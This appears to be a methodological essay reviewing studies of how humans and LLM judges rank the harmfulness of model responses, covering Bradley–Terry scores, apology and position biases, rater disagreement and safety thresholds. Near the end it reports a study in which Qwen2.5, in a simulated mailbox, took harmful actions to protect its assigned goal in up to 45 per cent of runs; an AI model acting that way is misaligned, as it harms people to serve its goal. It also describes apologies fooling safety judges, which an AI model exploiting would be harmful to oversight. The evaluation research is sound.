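In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used 1,020 prompts from HH-RLHF to find out which of three small language models was the most harmful. One prompt asked how to rob someone on the streets of New York. The models were Mistral 7B Instruct, MPT 7B Instruct and StableLM Tuned Alpha 7B. Their developers had trained them to follow instructions, but not with RLHF.

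Seventeen pairs of students on a graduate course each judged the responses to 60 prompts. They gave a 0 to every harmless response and ranked the harmful ones from 1 (least harmful) to 3 (most harmful), without ties. Five kinds of content counted as harmful: discriminatory language, offensive content, encouragement of violence or crime, invasions of privacy, and encouragement of bullying or hatred. The researchers did not count false statements as harmful because students would have had to check facts, so dangerously wrong medical advice could count as harmless. After cleaning, 984 prompts remained.

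| Model | Responses judged harmful | Mean rating | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 58% | 1.01 | 137 words |
| MPT | 61% | 1.01 | 165 words |
| StableLM | 49% | 0.80 | 100 words |

The mean ratings have margins of error of about 0.06. In pairwise comparisons, StableLM was also judged less harmful than Mistral and MPT, which were about even. Atil and colleagues counted these pairwise wins but did not fit Bradley–Terry scores.

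StableLM may have led because it was less capable, rather than more cautious. Nonsense is harmless, so in a comparison of harmfulness it helps a model as much as a well-judged refusal does. All three models often produced repetition or nonsense, though Mistral did so less than the others. StableLM wrote the shortest responses, and some were in Korean although every prompt was in English. Mistral's responses were more detailed, and some gave detailed guidance for harmful acts.

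The mean ratings are harder to interpret than the pairwise wins because a response's rating depends on the others it is rated with. A terrible response can get a 1 when rated with two harmless ones, because it is the only one to rank, but it gets a 3 when rated with two mildly harmful ones. Pairwise verdicts avoid this problem, since each depends only on which of two responses is worse.

The students ran the models themselves, so they could tell which model wrote each output. Each pair of students also submitted a single joint ranking, so we can't calculate how often two students would have agreed.

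### How closely LLM judges matched people

Atil and colleagues then gave the same task to three larger models from 2024. To compare two rankings they used rank-biased overlap,

$$(1-p)\sum_{d\ge 1}p^{\,d-1}A_d,$$

where $A_d$ is the share of items that the top $d$ places of both rankings have in common. The result lies between 0 and 1. With $p$ close to 1, as in this study, all depths count about equally. Two of the researchers also ranked five prompts from each student pair, 85 in total, as an expert check.

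| Human raters | Prompts | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 984 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Students | 85 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Experts | 85 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.57 |

The LLM judges agreed more with one another (0.70 to 0.79 on the full set) than with the students. Asking the LLM judges to reason before answering changed their agreement with the students by at most 0.02. The overlap between students and experts was 0.66.

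Atil and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are not yet on a par with people, but their results only partly support this. On the same 85 prompts, the experts were closer to the students than to any LLM judge, but the students were as close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet as to the experts.

It is also unclear how good an overlap of 0.6 is. If all three responses are ranked and the three depths count equally, two random orders would score 0.67 on average, because the lists always match completely at depth three. But raters ranked only the harmful responses, so many of the study's lists are shorter, and 0.6 is not necessarily worse than chance. Without a chance level, the figures are useful only for comparing raters with one another.

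People judged more responses harmful than any of the LLM judges did. The difference was smallest for MPT's responses, of which the students judged 61 per cent harmful and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 56 per cent. Atil and colleagues warn that automated moderation might therefore underestimate harm.

Part of this difference may arise because the prompts that Atil and colleagues gave the judges contain the three responses but not the user's question, which the students had seen. "Yes, that would work" is harmless on its own but not as a reply to someone planning a poisoning. A lenient judge also lists fewer responses as harmful, which lowers the overlap even when judge and student agree on the order. Plain pairwise verdicts on the same responses would have separated leniency from disagreement about the order, since a judge's general leniency cancels out in a comparison.

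Leniency doesn't explain every disagreement. For the robbery prompt, the students, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all considered a step-by-step plan the most harmful response. Llama 3.1 70B ranked that plan as the least harmful and a vague description of a suitable place as the most harmful.

### Apologies, false sources and the order of responses

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested whether LLM judges assess a response by its content or its surface features. They used 2,303 pairs of responses to 576 prompts about child sexual abuse, other sexual content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. Eleven judges from five model families chose the safer response in each pair or called a tie.

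In the first test, each judge compared a response with a superficially altered copy. In one version, the copy began with an apology for being unable to respond and then gave the original text in full. Both responses contain the same harmful material, so the right verdict is a tie. The second test used ordinary pairs of responses from two different models. The researchers added the apology to every response from one model and measured how much its win rate rose.

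The table shows six of the eleven judges. The first column is the share of verdicts for the apologetic copy minus the share for the original. For response order, a positive number means the judge favoured the first response, and a negative number means it favoured the second.

| Judge | Apology, same response | Apology, two models | Order, two models | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
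| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 | 71% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | 62% |

Nine of the eleven judges clearly preferred the apologetic copy. If two models are equally safe and one apologises before every response, a rise of 15 percentage points takes its win rate from 50 to 65 per cent, a lead of about 108 points on the 400-point scale. The other changes had less effect on comparisons between two models. An invented source lowered the win rate by up to 8 percentage points, and longer wording or a closing offer of further help changed it by at most 2.

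High agreement with people did not make a judge robust. Command R Plus was almost unaffected by the apology, yet it tied for the lowest agreement rate. Many safe responses in ordinary data are refusals that begin with an apology, so a judge that relies only on apologies will often agree with people.

Showing every pair in both orders cancels the effect of position, but the effect of apologies is harder to correct. An evaluator could add a term for apologies to the Bradley–Terry fit, as Arena does for length and formatting. But genuine refusals tend to begin with an apology, so the term would remove some of the credit a model deserves for refusing. It would be better to measure the judge's bias directly, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did, by adding apologies to responses and seeing how the verdicts change.

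The judges' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 62 to 71 per cent overall and was below 60 per cent on self-harm for every judge. On child sexual abuse material, where two specialists agreed with each other 97 per cent of the time, the judges reached only 66 to 78 per cent. Some of this gap may arise because the researchers encouraged people to pick the higher-quality response when both were equally safe, but told the judges to call a tie.

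Ten of the eleven judges sometimes changed their verdict when given the same pair again under identical settings. GPT-4 Turbo did so most often, in 5.7 per cent of cases, followed by Llama 3 70B at 4.2 per cent and GPT-4o at 3.1. These changes mostly cancelled out, and the overall win rates moved by less than one percentage point.

A majority vote among several judges helped. The best panel combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, the last two of which favour outputs in opposite positions. The panel agreed with people 70 per cent of the time and was less easily swayed than the typical single judge, but apologies and position still affected it. The researchers picked its members for their results on these same tests, so it may do worse on new data. All these judges date from 2023 and 2024, so an evaluator would have to repeat the tests to learn how current judges behave.

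### Do people agree about safety?

Human verdicts are a useful standard for LLM judges only if people agree with one another. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) includes a small check of this agreement. Its method, also called SHARD, trains a model to answer sensitive prompts more helpfully without becoming less safe. The LLM judge was Gemma 4 31B. For 50 pairs of responses, three crowdworkers each chose the more helpful response and the more harmless one, with ties allowed.

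The crowdworkers agreed moderately about helpfulness, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper gives no κ for harmlessness, but it was presumably 0.4 or lower, because the results table marks helpfulness, but not harmlessness, as having a κ above 0.4. Yet the LLM judge matched the human majority more often on harmlessness (81.6 per cent) than on helpfulness (75.5 per cent).

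The match rate was probably high and κ low because most pairs were tied on harmlessness. On the dataset that supplied the 50 pairs, Gemma called 91 to almost 100 per cent of harmlessness comparisons a tie, depending on the model. Two raters who each call a tie at random 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise pick a response by coin toss, would agree in 81.5 per cent of cases with a κ of zero. Testing whether people agree about harm would have required more pairs in which one response was clearly worse.

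Labels for single responses also vary between raters. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had five language models label responses about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of the responses. The models labelled each response "safe" or "unsafe" on its own, so some disagreements may arise only because one model has a stricter threshold than another.

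The researchers also examined human labels, using a dataset in which 123 raters each judged the same 350 conversations. They fitted a short list of rules to each rater's labels and compared it with the rules that best described safety experts' labels. Some raters had misunderstood the task and marked a harmless response as unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Others objected when a model changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic.

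Pairwise comparison would remove the first problem but not the other two. A rater who blames the response for the user's message blames both responses to that message equally. But if one model refuses and the other changes the subject, the verdict depends on what the rater thinks of changing the subject. Groups in the dataset also differed. For example, Millennial raters objected when a model replied kindly to a believer in a flat Earth and then moved on to Mount Everest, while older raters were more likely to accept it. A single Bradley–Terry score averages over these views, and its confidence interval does not show that raters disagree about what safety requires.

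### The missing zero

Bradley–Terry determines only the differences between models' scores, not how safe each model is, so the top-ranked model may still be unsafe even with perfect agreement. In Atil and colleagues' results, the least harmful of the three models still gave a harmful response to almost half the prompts.

Suppose 58 per cent of Mistral's responses and 49 per cent of StableLM's are harmful, independently of each other. Suppose also that raters split evenly when both responses are harmful, and that the evaluator drops pairs in which neither is. StableLM then leads by 40 points. If both models produced harmful responses a tenth as often, at 5.8 and 4.9 per cent, StableLM would lead by 30 points. A leaderboard reader could hardly tell the two situations apart. "Both are bad" votes would record the difference, but an ordinary fit discards that information.

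The convention of centring scores on their average makes this worse. If ten models are on the list and someone adds a model 1,100 points below their average, each of the ten gains 100 points without becoming any safer.

The harm severity scale in Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, has the same limitation and includes a partial remedy. They asked a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which of two harmful actions was worse. The 18 actions ranged from sending an outsider an internal meeting schedule to cancelling an emergency dispatch and leaving someone to die. The researchers averaged the probability the model gave each answer over five wordings and both orders of each pair, then fitted Bradley–Terry scores.

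One score per action described the comparisons very well. The fitted order matched the model's preference in 98 per cent of pairs and correctly predicted 96 per cent of pairs left out of the fit. But Jaipersaud and Creager note that the scale has no absolute zero, so they centre it by making the scores sum to zero.

They also put four reference outcomes into the comparisons: a ten-minute wait for an online service, the loss of a month's income, a life-threatening injury and the deaths of a hundred people. Knowing that an action ranks between losing a month's income and a life-threatening injury gives a reader a sense of its severity, which a score of 2 alone does not. This position stays meaningful when other actions are added to or removed from the list.

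The scale still describes one language model's opinion of described actions, not measured harm. The gap between two actions reflects how consistently the rater picks one as worse, not how much worse it is. A gap of 3 means that the rater picks the same action as worse 95 per cent of the time. A careful rater will almost always consider one death worse than a short delay, and a hundred deaths worse than one, so the two gaps could be about equal even though the differences in harm are not.

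Specialists could write a similar ladder of reference responses for each type of request to a model. For questions about weapons, the steps might be a refusal, general safety information, a vague description of a method and working instructions. Raters could then compare each model response with the ladder instead of with another model's response. Four references give five possible positions, and a rater who starts in the middle needs at most three comparisons to find the right one. The evaluator can then report how many of a model's responses lie above the step that specialists consider dangerous.

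Fitting one score per model against a single reference, such as a barely acceptable response, would need fewer judgements. This sets a zero point for the model's typical behaviour but does not bound how bad its worst responses can be.

### Dangerous once in 200 responses

Bradley–Terry counts how often a model wins and ignores how badly it loses. Suppose raters consider model A's response safer than model B's in 60 per cent of ordinary pairs, perhaps because A is more polite about sensitive topics. Once in 200 responses, however, A gives working instructions for something dangerous, and it loses all of those comparisons. B never does this. A's win rate is

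$$0.995\times 0.6 = 0.597,$$

which puts it 68 points ahead of B. Without the dangerous responses it would lead by 70 points, so they cost it only 2. A would have to be dangerous in one response out of six before the two models drew level.

If A writes a million responses a day to prompts like these, 5,000 of them are dangerous. Most people responsible for releasing a model would presumably choose B, but A ranks higher, and more judgements would only make its lead more certain.

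Comparisons are also an inefficient way to discover the problem. Even if the evaluator knew that A's lead should be 70 points, they would need about 100,000 verdicts to show that 68 is significantly lower. Reading 598 of A's responses gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one dangerous response, if the reader recognises it.

An evaluator could try to correct the ranking by giving dangerous responses more weight. In this example, A and B tie if each dangerous response counts as 40 losses. But the verdicts don't determine whether the right weight is 40 or 40,000, so the evaluator has to decide how many slightly worse responses are as bad as one dangerous response. The weighted scores would also no longer predict how often one model beats the other.

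The calculation assumes that raters notice the danger every time. If it appears late in a long response and some raters stop reading before they reach it, A's lead gets even closer to 70 points.

### Using thresholds and comparisons together

Absolute thresholds deal with both limits, since a count of dangerous responses has a true zero and doesn't depend on the other models. Manoranjan and colleagues added such tests for this reason. They point out that a model's new responses may tie with its old ones on harmlessness because they are just as unsafe.

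Their results for Mistral 7B illustrate this. When the model rewrote its responses with SHARD, the new versions tied with the originals in 91 and 97 per cent of harmlessness comparisons on two datasets. After training, the model complied with 38.8 per cent of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. (About half of these were probably requests for copyrighted text. The published breakdown matches the total only if two of its figures for this model are swapped.)

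However, an absolute figure depends heavily on the test, so it is of little use without the prompts. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels single responses, classified 96.2 per cent of the same model's responses to the study's own prompts as safe. Both figures may be correct, because the prompts and the definitions of harm are different.

A low count of harmful acts can also have the same innocent explanation as StableLM's lead. Jaipersaud and Creager placed Qwen2.5 in a simulated mailbox where it could protect its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. It acted harmfully in 2.8 per cent of runs, but in 84 per cent it neither did so nor refused. Of the runs that reached a decision, about one in six ended in harm. When the messages were already open and the prompt stated that only the harmful action would preserve the goal, the model acted harmfully in 45.3 per cent of all runs.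 An evaluator who saw only the 2.8 per cent figure might have thought that the model usually refused.

Thresholds also treat all responses on one side as equal. A yes-or-no label gives the same mark to the vague answer about robbery and the step-by-step plan, while a comparison shows which is worse. This matters when nearly every response falls on the same side. If two versions of a model both fail on 60 per cent of prompts, comparisons can still show that the newer version's failures are less detailed, so the developer can see that training is having some effect.

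When deciding on a release, it makes sense to apply the threshold first. The evaluator counts each model's dangerous responses, excludes any model above an agreed threshold, and ranks the rest using comparisons. In the example with models A and B, a threshold of one in 1,000 excludes A, however far it leads B in the comparisons.

Such a limit requires many responses. If an evaluator reads $n$ responses and finds none that are dangerous, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a model is dangerous less than once in 1,000 responses therefore takes about 3,000 responses with no dangerous ones, and showing less than once in 10,000 takes about 30,000. An LLM judge can do the first reading if specialists check what it flags. If the judge catches every dangerous response but wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, 1,000 of A's responses produce 5 correct flags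 and 20 false ones, so specialists read 25 responses instead of 1,000. This method fails if an apology in a dangerous response can lead the judge to pass it, because specialists see only the flagged responses.

### A test of safety verdicts under time limits

Most research on hurried raters concerns correctness or relevance. Atil, Manoranjan and their colleagues did not vary how long people had to judge safety, so their results cannot show whether a time limit would shrink the gaps between models or reverse them. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning raters different time limits for the same pairs and fitting Bradley–Terry scores separately for each limit.

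Thirty seconds, two minutes and no limit would be reasonable choices. The pairs should include several kinds, because hurried raters may do well on some and badly on others:

| Pair | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A refusal and a response that plainly complies | Whether raters manage the easy cases |
| Two long responses, one with harmful detail near the end | Whether raters read far enough |
| A harmful response that opens with an apology and a harmless one that doesn't | Whether raters fall back on a surface cue |
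| Two harmful responses, one more detailed | Whether raters can still order degrees of harm |

Specialists without a time limit would first decide which response in each pair is safer. The raters should not know which models wrote the responses, and the responses should appear in random order. The software would record the verdict, the decision time, how far the rater had scrolled and whether the rater had finished reading. Every rater should have to answer when time runs out, since dropping unfinished pairs would mostly remove the long and difficult ones.

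If hurried raters guess, their verdicts on all four kinds of pair will move towards an even split. If they rely on the apology, they will pick the harmful response in most pairs of the third kind, and a model that apologises before complying will rise in the ranking as the time limit gets shorter. The analysis must therefore compare the four kinds separately, because an average over all pairs could hide a reversal in one of them.

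The experiment would not have to be very large. For the conventional 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in correct verdicts from 80 to 70 per cent, it would need about 290 verdicts per limit for each kind of pair. With three limits and four kinds of pair, that is roughly 3,500 verdicts, though the true number would be somewhat higher because verdicts from the same rater or on the same pair are not independent. To cover rare dangerous responses as well, the researchers could hide a few among ordinary pairs and record how often raters under each limit report them.
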